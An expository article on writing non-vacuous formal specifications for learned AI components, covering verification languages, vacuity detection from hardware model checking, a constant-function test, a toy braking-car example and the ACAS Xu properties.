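# Non-vacuous formal specifications for learned AI components

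## What it means to specify a learned component

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do. Engineers have written specifications for circuits, protocols and programs for decades, and they use a verifier, a program that searches for a proof, to establish that a system meets them. The proof shows only that the system meets its specification, so it has little value if the specification is too weak. This problem is acute for neural networks, because a network that ignores its input, refuses every request or keeps a vehicle parked would meet many of the specifications people write for them. The study of non-vacuous specifications concerns how to write specifications that exclude such networks, and how to check a specification before relying on a proof that a system meets it.

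### Functions, specifications and verifiers

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Once training has stopped, the component is a function. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines this function as a graph of arithmetic operations that turns a list of n real numbers, x, into a list of m real numbers, f(x). The properties in the book constrain the network's outputs for given inputs, not its internal workings.

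A specification fixes, for every input x that it covers, an admissible set S(x) of outputs. The component meets the specification if f(x) lies in S(x) for each of those inputs. In practice people rarely list sets. They write a formula:

for all x: P(x) implies Q(x, f(x)).

The precondition P determines which inputs the specification covers, and the postcondition Q is the relation the output must satisfy for those inputs. If P(x) is true, S(x) is the set of outputs y for which Q(x, y) is true. If P(x) is false, any output is allowed.

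ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, is a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each network takes measurements of its own aircraft and an intruder and returns a score for each of five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. As Albarghouthi presents it, one property has the precondition that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own velocity is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. The property doesn't constrain the scores when the intruder is 50,000 feet away, because the precondition isn't met.

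Some requirements do not fit the formula because they compare the component's outputs on two or more inputs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output. Any formula for such a multi-run property must contain f at least twice, and giving each input its own set of admissible outputs cannot express the property.

A verifier takes the network and the formula and returns either a proof that the formula holds for every x or a counterexample, an input that makes P true and Q false. Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it, although rounding errors may change the verdict close to the boundary of the admissible set. Proofs can take a lot of computation. The problem is NP-hard even for linear specifications, as *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes, so verifiers often run out of time and return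 no answer. The scoring at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, allows for timeouts. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a more general setup in which the verifier takes a third input, a model of the environment in which the system operates. Network verifiers usually omit this model, so their results cover the network's outputs but not the effects of those outputs in the world.

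### A car and an obstacle

In this example, a network controls a car's speed. The network receives the distance d, in metres, to a stationary obstacle straight ahead, with 10 ≤ d ≤ 90, and sets a speed v between 0 and 30 m/s. The road is dry, and the brakes act at once, slowing the car at 5 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) metres before it stops, so this car needs v²/10 metres. That is 10 metres from 10 m/s, 40 metres from 20 m/s and 90 metres from 30 m/s. The highest speed from which the car can stop in time is therefore 10 m/s at the shortest distance and 30 m/s, the maximum the network can set, at the longest.

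The learned component is a function from distances to speeds, and its precondition is 10 ≤ d ≤ 90. At least three postconditions are plausible, and they allow the car to behave in very different ways.

People do verify controllers like the one in this toy example. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) covers adaptive cruise control, where a network chooses a car's acceleration relative to the vehicle in front. The network may hold the relative speed v_rel only while 2B(p_rel + T·v_rel) > v_rel², where p_rel is the gap, B the strongest braking and T the time between decisions. Dividing both sides by 2B shows that the gap remaining after one more decision period must exceed the braking distance. When B = 5 and T approaches zero, this becomes the toy car's stopping condition.

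### Why nobody wrote the rule down

School physics supplies a formula for the car, but there is none for the tasks that made neural networks famous. In a paper that first appeared in 2016, Seshia and colleagues listed specification among five obstacles to verified AI. Their example was a module in an autonomous vehicle that distinguishes humans from other objects. They asked what its specification would be and what language to write it in, and left both questions open.

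Albarghouthi illustrates the difficulty with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small program computes the factorial function. Turing could compare the program with an existing mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has a definition of what it is for an image to contain a cat. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, argues that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need the network. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, likewise describe a functional specification for images or text as often impractical, if not impossible. The difficulty remains even though verifiers have improved a great deal since 2016.

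A specification's precondition ought to cover the inputs the network will receive in use, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set either. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

Some learned components, however, do have a rule. The ACAS Xu networks compress a very large table of rules that engineers already had. Other benchmarks in the 2026 competition include learned database indexes, where the right answer is already known and the specification bounds the prediction error. They also include networks that predict solutions to a power-grid optimisation problem whose constraints are ordinary equations. In cases like these, engineers use a network because it is smaller or faster than the alternative,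 and much of the specification exists before training begins. Knowing why a component was trained can therefore help establish how much of its specification already exists.

Where the rule really is missing, researchers have mostly turned to properties that don't require a definition of the task. By far the most popular is robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input should not change the output much. It can be stated for a dog classifier without defining a dog. Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the whole system instead of the component. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves" is easy to formalise and does not refer to the network. But proving this property requires a model of the car's environment, and they rank environment modelling as their first challenge, since in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the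 relevant variables. Their proposal therefore replaces a missing definition of the task with a missing model of the environment. This may still be an improvement, because a distance is much easier to define than a pedestrian.

### What the specification languages can express

A requirement must be written in a language the verifier can read, and that language limits what can be checked. The standard language is VNN-LIB, a text format that accompanies a network stored in the ONNX format. According to Alberti and colleagues, a file in the original version, 1.0, can state only that if every input number lies within fixed bounds, then every output number lies within fixed bounds and one chosen output is smaller than certain others. Cordeiro and colleagues give the typical problem as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where the postcondition Q depends on the input x only through the output f(x).

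Published accounts disagree about how much arithmetic VNN-LIB 1.0 permitted. Cordeiro and colleagues say it was limited to linear arithmetic over inputs and outputs, while Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. No definitive text settles the matter, because version 1.0 never had a formal syntax. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool builders ended up with mutually incompatible variants.

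Some benchmarks work around the limits of the specification format by moving part of the specification into the network. LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and its specification requires the output to stay within a margin of a linear function of the input. The format cannot express this, so the benchmark adds a connection to the network that carries the inputs through to the output side, followed by a layer that computes the linear function. The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines, which the format lacks, so it builds the evaluation of the constraints into the network and leaves only a bound on the result in the specification file. Both workarounds work, but someone who opens only the specification file sees a bound on an output and cannot tell whether it ties that output to the input.

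Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, removes several of these obstacles. A query can now refer to values in hidden layers and declare several networks, or the same network twice, as monotonicity requires. The query's author must also declare a numeric type. Many verifiers reason about real numbers while the deployed network computes in floating point, so a proof about real numbers may not hold for the deployed network. Declaring the type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore this difference. Roy and colleagues also supply a formal semantics, which they have checked in the proof assistant Agda.

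The new version still has limits. It supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are enough to express a braking condition such as v² ≤ 10d, but a sine must still go into the network. Its assertions contain no quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"), and an author can only ask whether some input makes all the assertions true. To prove a property, the author therefore writes its negation. For the car, that means asking whether there is a distance between 10 and 90 at which v² > 10d. The property holds if no such distance exists.

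Adoption has been quick, at least nominally. Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 file, but most can also be expressed in the older format, sometimes only after modifying the network. According to the competition's table, the four benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0 account for 200 of 3,618 instances. One of them is a non-linear adaptive cruise control problem.

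Two research languages let authors write specifications at a higher level than VNN-LIB. The CAISAR platform uses WhyML, a language from conventional program verification, in which a property can use explicit quantifiers, involve several models, and refer directly to a dataset. CAISAR translates the property for nine existing verifiers. Where a verifier's own language can't express the property, CAISAR automatically edits the network to make up for it, much as was done by hand for LinearizeNN. Vehicle, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe, can also turn a specification into a training objective or pass it to Agda for a proof about the surrounding program. It addresses what they call the embedding gap, the distance between quantities meaningful to the author and the raw numbers that a network consumes. For example, if a network encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a simple low-level query covers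 the whole interval between them, including meaningless values such as 0.97.

These languages make it easier to write the intended formula. They leave open whether the formula is any good.

### Whether a specification can be met, and by what

A verifier checks whether a particular component meets a specification, which is a separate question from whether any component can meet it, whether a useless component can meet it, and whether the specification captures what its authors wanted.

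A specification is feasible if it allows at least one output for every input it covers. For example, a specification might require the car to drive at 15 m/s or more, so as not to hold up traffic, and to be able to stop before the obstacle. The car needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s, so the admissible set is empty for any shorter distance. A verifier will find a counterexample in every network its users try, and they may retrain for weeks before anyone suspects the specification. A network may be unable to satisfy even a feasible specification. If the car's speed must be 0 below 50 metres and at least 10 m/s from 50 metres on, there is an allowed speed at every distance. But the standard networks in this field compute continuous functions, which cannot jump from 0 to 10 m/s at 50 metres.

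A trivial implementation is a component that meets a specification without doing the task. Albarghouthi gives a property for a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum: the predicted next state must have no more energy than the current one. This is sound physics, and it even mentions the input. A network that predicts, whatever it receives, a pendulum hanging motionless at its lowest point satisfies it perfectly. So does a network that copies its input. The cruise controller has the same feature, because its rules allow full braking at any time without conditions. There the permission is deliberate, since a safe fallback must always be available. It becomes a problem only if someone reads the safety proof as evidence that the car drives. (A close relative is vacuous satisfaction, where a specification holds although some part of it plays no role in its holding.)

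Whether a specification is feasible and whether it has a trivial implementation depend only on the formula, not on the network under test. Both properties combine "for every input" with "there is an output", which a VNN-LIB query cannot express.

A specification is adequate to the extent that it matches what the people who wrote it wanted. No formal test can fully settle this, because what they wanted is not written down. For example, braking at 5 m/s² is an assumption about tyres and weather, the obstacle may be a cyclist coming the other way, and d may be a camera's estimate. Albarghouthi remarks that ACAS Xu needs an expert in collision avoidance to propose the properties, and that even the expert may miss corner cases. Like others in the field, he thinks specification is harder than verification.

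A specification can also pass every formal check and still be wrong. Suppose a car's rule sets its speed to v = 30 − d/3, in m/s, when it is d metres from an obstacle. Every distance has exactly one allowed speed, the speed varies continuously, and no network that ignores its input can comply. A verifier could certify a network that follows the rule to within rounding error. That network would set a speed of nearly 27 m/s ten metres from the obstacle, and the car needs 71 metres to stop from that speed. The author gave the slope the wrong sign, and the only way to find the error is to compare the formula with what a car is supposed to do.

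## When a proof succeeds for the wrong reason

Hardware verifiers ran into weak specifications long before anyone tried to verify a neural network, and they developed a theory of them. Their main tool is the model checker, a program that determines whether every possible run of a finite model of a system has a given property. If a run violates the property, the model checker returns that run for the engineer to study. If none does, most model checkers return only a yes, as Armoni, Fix and colleagues noted in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (2003). But the model or the specification may still contain a mistake, and a yes doesn't help the engineer find it.

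A property of the form "if A, then B" holds in any run where A never happens, because an implication is true whenever its antecedent is false. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) credit the original name for this problem, antecedent failure, to Beatty and Bryant's *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994). Network specifications have the same form. If someone mistypes the toy car's precondition 10 ≤ d ≤ 90 as 90 ≤ d ≤ 10, no distance satisfies it, and a verifier can prove any postcondition for any network.

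Three years later Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, gave the problem its first formal treatment, calling it vacuity. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing* (2008), quote the IBM group's experience that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. The group added that "vacuous passes always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or its environment, meaning whatever surrounds the circuit and feeds it inputs. The 20% figure is one laboratory's rule of thumb for first runs, when models and specifications are likely to be at their roughest, so it gives no rate for mature specifications, let alone for neural networks. Without a further check, an engineer would have counted the vacuous passes as successes, because the model checker reported that those specifications held.

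Some engineers already wrote extra formulas by hand to check that the preconditions in their specifications could occur. Six years after the IBM paper, Armoni and colleagues believed that this rather unsystematic approach was still usual in industry.

### Requests and grants

Model checkers commonly use linear temporal logic (LTL) to express properties that unfold over time. An LTL formula describes a run, which is an endless sequence of moments. At each moment, propositions such as req ("there is a request") are true or false. G p means p is true now and at every later moment, F p means p is true now or at some later moment, and X p means p is true at the next moment. p U q means q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before then. A system satisfies a formula if all its runs do.

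The standard example in this literature is "every request is eventually followed by a grant":

G(req → F grant).

An arbiter is a circuit that grants devices access to a shared bus. If a modelling mistake means that no device ever sends a request, the formula G(req → F grant), which requires every request to be granted eventually, holds even if the arbiter is completely broken. Replacing grant with false shows which part of the formula contributes nothing. F false is never true, so the formula reduces to G ¬req, which means that there is never a request. The faulty model satisfies this stronger formula too, so what the original requires after a request makes no difference. Any arbiter would pass in this environment, and Gurfinkel and Chechik observe that the environment alone is responsible for the result.

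The formula also holds if requests do arrive but the arbiter grants access at every moment, whether or not a device has requested it. Replacing req with true gives G F grant, which says that grants keep coming forever. The arbiter satisfies this formula too, so the requests play no role in its success. It is the hardware counterpart of a network that ignores its input. This is not antecedent failure, because the antecedent is true whenever a device sends a request.

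A system satisfies the original formula non-vacuously only if it violates both of the stronger ones. It must have a run that contains a request, which violates G ¬req, and a run in which grants eventually stop, which violates G F grant. (Requests must also stop in that run, or the original formula would fail.) When an engineer checks the two stronger formulas, the model checker returns such runs as counterexamples. These runs show how the system satisfies the original formula, while the first check only reported that it did.

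### An exact definition

Beer and colleagues used substitution to define "plays no role" precisely. Let φ be a formula that a system M satisfies, and let ψ be a subformula, meaning any part of φ that is itself a formula. Then ψ does not affect φ in M if M still satisfies φ whatever other formula replaces ψ. There are infinitely many possible replacements, and the verdict also depends on the language. Armoni and colleagues give a case in which the same formula, checked on the same system, passes vacuously in LTL but not in a slightly richer logic.

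They therefore replaced the long list of substitutions by a single quantified variable. On their definition, ψ does not affect φ in M if

M satisfies ∀x. φ[ψ ← x].

Here x is a new proposition, and φ[ψ ← x] is φ with every occurrence of ψ replaced by x. The quantifier ∀x requires φ[ψ ← x] to hold for every choice of the moments at which x is true. M satisfies φ vacuously if some subformula of φ does not affect φ in M. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) uses the same definition and extends the method to specification languages with regular expressions.

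Armoni and colleagues quantify over the values of x separately along each run, so x may be true on one visit to a state and false on the next. If x instead had a fixed value in each state of the system, adding an unrelated signal to the design could split some states in two and change the verdict on a formula that never mentions the signal. The state-based version also takes far more computation to check on large systems.

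Kupferman and Vardi had already found a shortcut that avoids the quantifier in most cases. It tests one occurrence of a subformula at a time, using the occurrence's polarity. An occurrence is positive if it is under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. Since req → F grant means ¬req ∨ F grant, req is negative in the request formula and grant is positive. Making a positive occurrence true at more moments can't make a true formula false. The hardest replacement for it is therefore false, and if the system satisfies the formula with that replacement, it does so with any other. For a negative occurrence, the hardest replacement is true. Each test takes one more run of the model checker, and the number of tests is proportional to the formula's length.

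The shortcut does not work for a subformula that occurs both positively and negatively. In p → X p ("if p is true now, it is true at the next moment"), replacing both occurrences of p with true gives a formula that always holds, and so does replacing both with false. But the formula fails if p is replaced with a variable that is true now and false at the next moment, so p may well matter. Armoni and colleagues handle such cases by adding one variable to the model and having the model checker try every value for it at every step.

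Testing each occurrence alone can also miss vacuity. Every system satisfies G(p → p), so p contributes nothing. But replacing only the first p with true gives G p, and replacing only the second with false gives G ¬p. A system may violate both, which makes each occurrence appear to matter. Testing only p as a whole fails on p ∧ G(q → p) in a system where q is never true, because p as a whole affects the result but its second occurrence doesn't. Armoni and colleagues concluded that a thorough tool should test individual occurrences as well as whole subformulas, and they left users to decide which alerts to ignore.

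They built such a tool at Intel and tried it on seven properties from real processor designs. Running times varied widely. For one property, the ordinary proof took 611 seconds, and checking its four strengthened versions took 16,132. A second model checker, better suited to finding counterexamples, refuted all four in 25 seconds but failed to finish on several other properties. In another property, 13 of the 22 parts tested were idle. The check was most useful where engineers had reduced a model or added assumptions to make the proof tractable, and had removed something important in the process. In one such case, a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed a signal at a constant value.

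### Vacuity without a system

All of this requires a system to check. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, 2008) examines what can be said about a formula alone, before anyone has built a system meant to satisfy it. The paper considers two definitions of inherent vacuity.

A formula φ is inherently vacuous by mutation if it has a subformula ψ such that φ is equivalent to ∀x. φ[ψ ← x]. In other words, a part of the formula can vary freely without changing which systems satisfy the whole. Their example is

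G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant).

At every moment the system is either busy or not, and the formula requires a grant to follow in both cases, so it is equivalent to G F grant. The formula therefore does not depend on busy, and replacing busy with x gives an equivalent formula.

A formula is inherently vacuous by model if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. This looks weaker than requiring the same subformula to be idle in all of those systems, but Fisman and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. If one subformula is idle in every system that satisfies the formula, then each of those systems satisfies it vacuously. For the other direction, suppose that every system satisfying φ does so vacuously, but that no single subformula is idle in all of them. Then for each of the k subformulas ψ₁, …, ψₖ, there is a system Kᵢ that satisfies φ and in which ψᵢ is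 not idle. Together, these k systems form one large system that may start in any of them. Every run of the large system is a run of some Kᵢ, so the large system satisfies φ, and by assumption it does so vacuously. Some subformula ψⱼ must then be idle in it. But every run of Kⱼ is also a run of the large system, so ψⱼ is idle in Kⱼ as well, which contradicts the choice of Kⱼ.

The argument works only for systems that can have more than one run. A deterministic structure here has one starting state and one successor for each state, so it has only one run. In any single run that satisfies the formula p ∨ q, p or q is true at the start. If p is true, q is idle, and if q is true, p is idle. Every deterministic structure that satisfies p ∨ q therefore does so vacuously, although neither p nor q can be dropped from the formula. This exception does not apply to a deterministic system that reacts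 to inputs, because it has one run for each sequence of inputs. The proof works for such systems if we add a few input signals used only to select which of the k systems to run. A trained network, with one output for each of many inputs, is closer to this kind of system than to a structure with a single run.

Detecting inherent vacuity is no harder than the basic sanity checks people already run. The strengthened formula always implies the original, since x could behave exactly as ψ does, and only the converse needs checking. It fails if some run satisfies φ while some choice of x makes φ[ψ ← x] false. So for each subformula one asks whether

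φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x]

is satisfiable. If it is not, ψ is idle. This is an ordinary LTL formula, and standard procedures decide its satisfiability in polynomial space (PSPACE), meaning that the memory they need grows only polynomially with the formula's length, although the running time may grow exponentially. When the specification is for a system that reacts to inputs, the check takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether any such system can meet a specification at all already costs that much.

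Equivalence also changes for systems that react to inputs, because a system cannot choose its inputs. Fisman and colleagues give a formula that requires either that grants recur forever or that every busy moment lead to a later moment with a grant and no busy signal. The busy signal is an input, so no system can guarantee that it will ever go away. The second alternative is therefore useless to a designer, and the full formula amounts to the first alternative, G F grant, even though the full formula and G F grant differ on some runs.

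Less obvious versions of the busy formula do turn up, though Fisman and colleagues concede that nobody would deliberately write the formula itself. Different people may write the rules for different operating modes without noticing that together the rules cover every mode. A beginner might also make a logical mistake, such as formalising "if signal error is asserted, it will remain asserted forever" as G(error → (error U error)). "Error until error" is true as soon as error is true, so the formula holds in every system. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real hardware block that found 9 of 17 formulas redundant.

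Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) applied the same idea to car components at Bosch in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*. In one example, the first requirement is that if a driver presses a button for more than 5 seconds, an assist function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds. The second is that the button is never pressed for more than 3 seconds. A system can satisfy both, so an ordinary consistency check passes, but the button is never pressed long enough to trigger the first requirement. They suggest applying the 3-second limit only before start-up. They automatically checked more than 200 requirements from 10 components. Eight components had no vacuity, one had a single case, and the tool could not handle the tenth.

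This rate is much lower than 9 in 17, but the studies counted different things. The hardware study looked for any formula that the others already implied. Post and colleagues looked for requirements whose later phases could be removed without changing what the set as a whole requires. They also believe that manual reviews catch most vacuities while requirements are being written, so an automatic check run later should find fewer.

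### Alerts that engineers ignore

Inherent vacuity is not always a mistake. Fisman and colleagues point out that someone writing a specification with two modes might keep the longer formula on purpose, because the modes will need different rules later or because somebody may add a third. Vacuity in a finished system can also be acceptable. An arbiter that grants the bus to each device in turn, whether or not the device has requested it, satisfies the request formula vacuously, and its designer may be happy with that.

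*Vacuity in practice* (2015), by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, raises a practical objection to vacuity detection. Some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that take a lot of computation, yet published studies report that people doing verification do not regard every vacuity as a problem. A user may wait a long time for results she has no interest in. Shoham Ben-David also co-wrote the 1997 paper, which claimed that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the 1997 IBM method applied to a limited class of formulas and later definitions flag many more cases.

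Ben-David and colleagues proposed a narrower notion, temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to preconditions that unfold over time. Suppose a property requires that whenever an acknowledgement follows a request, data arrive one step later. If requests occur but the system never acknowledges them, the precondition is only ever partly met, and the property holds without ever requiring data to arrive. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. The model checker can detect it and explain its cause using the automaton it already builds from the property, which adds negligible running time.

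Checking only for antecedent failure is sensible for hardware, but for a learned component it discards a useful alert. The arbiter that grants at every moment would pass this check without a warning, because requests do arrive and grants follow. So would any network that produces the same acceptable output for every input. Engineers can tolerate an arbiter that ignores requests if it shares the bus fairly, but a network that ignores its input has usually failed at the task it was trained for.

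### A formula with no idle part

Even the broad definitions miss some cases, including the toy car's stopping condition, v² ≤ 10d for distances from 10 to 90 metres. The theory concerns propositions, but it extends easily to numbers by replacing one quantity with a variable x and requiring the formula to hold for every value x can take. Replacing d gives v² ≤ 10x for every x from 10 to 90. The hardest case is x = 10, so the strengthened formula amounts to v ≤ 10. This is stricter than the original, which allows 20 m/s at 40 metres. Replacing v requires every speed up to 30 m/s to be safe, which is true only at 90 metres. Neither replacement is equivalent to the original, so speed and distance both matter to the stopping condition, and it is not inherently vacuous. Yet a network that sets a constant speed of 10 m/s, whatever the distance, meets it.

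A vacuity check on that network would raise an alert, because the network also satisfies v ≤ 10. But a small change to the network can remove the alert. If the network holds 10 m/s up to 80 metres and then raises the speed gradually to 11 m/s at 90, it violates v ≤ 10, so the distance counts as affecting the result and the check passes. The car still drives at only 10 m/s at 80 metres, where 28 would be safe.

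Ball and Kupferman acknowledge that a specification may still be incomplete after a successful proof and a vacuity check, and that its completeness depends entirely on the competence of the person who wrote it. If the specification omits a behaviour, the designer has probably overlooked it too, since the same person often designs the system and writes the specification. Coverage methods address this problem by altering the system instead of the formula.

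One setting in the framework of Fisman and colleagues does flag the stopping condition. Designers can ask whether any system could meet a strengthened formula, even if it is not equivalent to the original. A network can meet v ≤ 10, so the stopping condition is flagged. The ordinary request formula is flagged too, because an arbiter can meet G F grant. Fisman and colleagues offer this as a hint that a specification may need tightening, mainly for people who generate systems automatically from specifications, and they warn that the strengthened formula may not be what the author wants. For the car it isn't, since v ≤ 10 would make slow driving compulsory. The formula v² ≤ 10d lacks a lower limit on speed, and varying its existing parts will not supply one.

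## Constraining outputs alone, or outputs in relation to inputs

One test of any specification for a learned component is whether a single output is acceptable for every input. If one is, a network can meet the specification without using its input, as in the example of the car that meets the stopping condition at a constant 10 m/s.

### The constant-function test

The derivation is elementary and does not come from a published source. Take a component that returns the same output c whatever it receives. It meets the specification exactly when c lies in S(x) for every input x. The outputs with this property form the intersection of all the admissible sets,

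C = ⋂ S(x), taken over every input x.

A constant component can therefore meet the specification if and only if C is non-empty. Inputs outside the precondition don't affect C, since the specification allows any output for them.

An output-only specification has the same admissible set S for every input it covers, so C is S. If the specification is feasible, S contains at least one output, and a component that always returns that output passes. Making S smaller can exclude some constants, but no feasible output-only specification excludes all of them. In the limiting case, no input satisfies the precondition, as with the mistyped 90 ≤ d ≤ 10. Nothing then restricts the intersection, so C contains every possible output and every component passes, constant or not.

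An empty C is useful evidence only if the specification is feasible. If S(x) is empty for even one input, C is empty too, and no component passes, constant or not. The test therefore needs a separate check that every S(x) is non-empty. If that check passes and C is empty, any component that meets the specification must return different outputs for at least two inputs. This is a weak requirement, because a component can meet it while ignoring nearly all of its input.

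The test is easier to apply when the output is a single number and each admissible set is an interval from a lower limit l(x) to an upper limit u(x). To satisfy the specification, a constant output must be at least as large as every lower limit and no larger than any upper limit. Every constant fails exactly when the lower limit for one input is above the upper limit for another. A reviewer can check two such inputs by hand, and they are enough to show that the specification requires the component to use its input.

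The test is closely related to vacuity. Applying the vacuity theory's substitution to the input in "y is in S(x)" gives "y is in S(x′) for every x′", which means that y is in C. This strengthened formula is an output-only specification. If C equals S(x) for every covered input, the input doesn't affect which outputs are admissible, and the original specification is inherently vacuous. If C is empty, no component can meet the strengthened formula, so no constant meets the original. The stopping condition falls between these cases because its C is non-empty but smaller than most of its admissible sets.

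Fisman and colleagues offer designers the option of asking whether any system could meet the strengthened formula. For a component that maps one input to one output, this check gives the same result as the constant-function test when the part being varied is the input.

Multi-run properties have no admissible sets to intersect, so one can instead substitute a constant c for f directly. The requirement that a larger input never produce a smaller output then becomes c ≤ c, which is always true. Robustness also holds for any constant.

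### Three specifications for one car

The toy car shows how the test separates specifications that look similar. The three below all apply to distances from 10 to 90 metres.

| Specification | Speeds allowed at 10 m | Speeds allowed at 90 m | Constant speeds that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit: 0 ≤ v ≤ 30 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 30 |
| Stopping condition: 0 ≤ v and v² ≤ 10d | 0 to 10 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 10 |
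| Speed band: 0.8√(10d) ≤ v ≤ √(10d) | 8 to 10 | 24 to 30 | none |

The speed limit is an output-only specification, and a network that always sets 30 m/s meets it. The car needs 90 metres to stop from that speed. If it starts braking 10 metres from the obstacle, it is still travelling at about 28 m/s when it hits. A verifier would still correctly prove that this network meets the specification.

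Lowering the limit could make the output-only specification safe. To guarantee that the car can stop from 10 metres away, the limit must be 10 m/s or less, but the same limit then applies at 90 metres, where 30 m/s would be safe. Any output-only rule has this drawback, because it must be strict enough for the worst-case input and is then equally strict for every other input.

The stopping condition removes the drawback by letting the limit rise with the distance. It refers to the input and excludes the network that always drives at 30 m/s. But its admissible sets are nested, because the speeds allowed at 10 metres are also allowed at every greater distance. Their intersection is therefore the smallest set, 0 to 10 m/s, and any constant speed in that range passes, including zero. A constant output can also satisfy any other rule that sets only an upper limit, as long as one permitted output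 lies below the limit for every input. Many safety requirements have this form, since they limit how much of something dangerous a component may do.

The speed band adds a lower limit. At 90 metres the car must do at least 24 m/s, and at 10 metres it may do at most 10 m/s, so no constant speed is acceptable at both distances. The specification is also feasible, because 0.8√(10d) is always below √(10d). Even a component as simple as the straight line v = 7.5 + d/4 meets it, touching the upper limit at both ends and never falling below about 87% of it.

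A component that meets the speed band must use at least five different speeds as the distance d goes from 10 to 90 metres. A fixed speed c is acceptable as long as √(10d) is between c and 1.25c. Over these distances √(10d) goes from 10 to 30, and four such ranges laid end to end from 10 reach only 24.4. The minimum number of different outputs that a specification requires is a rough measure of how strongly it ties outputs to inputs. The constant-function test checks only whether that number is greater than one.

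### What a lower limit does and does not add

The speed band is a two-sided specification, meaning that it bounds both harm and uselessness. The upper limit rules out a car going too fast to stop, and because there is also a lower limit, a car that stays parked violates the specification through inaction.

Excluding inaction is easier than excluding constants. If an author adds v ≥ 5 to the stopping condition, the parked car fails, but a network that always drives at 7 m/s passes. Constants can still pass when both limits depend on the distance. If the factor in the speed band were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the car would have to drive at between 3 and 10 m/s at 10 metres and between 9 and 30 m/s at 90 metres, so every constant speed from 9 to 10 m/s would pass. In general, a factor k excludes constants only if 30k > 10, or k > 1/3. A specification must therefore mention the input to exclude constants,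 but that is not sufficient, even when it sets both upper and lower limits.

The lower limit also has drawbacks. The upper limit follows from the physics of braking, but an author has to choose and defend the lower limit of 80% of the highest safe speed. The lower limit may also prohibit sensible behaviour, such as slowing down in fog, because the speed band depends only on the distance. If strict, it would rule out full braking as a fallback. An author can narrow the precondition so that the lower limit applies only in good conditions, or instead require the car to reach its destination in a reasonable time. The second option is an input–outcome specification, which needs a model of the road and the car.

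These are good reasons to leave a lower limit out of a safety specification, but the remaining upper limit is not evidence that the car is useful. If the author omits the lower limit on purpose, other evidence, such as a measurement of how fast the car drives, has to show that the network does its job.

### Ten properties for aircraft

The ACAS Xu properties are a less artificial case, and most work on network verification has used them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced them, along with a solver for networks built from rectified linear units, which are nodes that replace negative values with zero. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks covers one combination of the previous advisory and τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. A network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five advisories: clear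 of conflict (which tells the pilot to do nothing), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

Katz and colleagues listed ten properties and the networks to which each applies. The table gives the conditions in outline.

| Property | Situation | Requirement on the scores | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear of conflict at most 1,500 | All 45 |
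| 2 | As in property 1 | Clear of conflict not the highest | The 36 whose previous advisory was a turn |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, approaching | Clear of conflict not the lowest | 42 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly | Clear of conflict not the lowest | The same 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right the lowest | Previously clear of conflict, τ = 0 |
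| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict the lowest | Previously clear of conflict, τ = 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn the lowest | Previously clear of conflict, τ = 100 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation | Clear of conflict or weak left the lowest | Previously weak left, τ = 100 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby | Strong left the lowest | Previously weak right, τ = 5 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict the lowest | Previously strong left, τ = 20 |

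Properties 3 and 4 leave out the three networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict and whose τ is 60, 80 or 100.

Each property, taken alone, is an output-only specification for the inputs it covers, so some constant function satisfies it. The more informative check is whether any constant function satisfies all the properties that apply to the same network. *Reluplex* does not report this check, but anyone can do it from the paper's list of properties.

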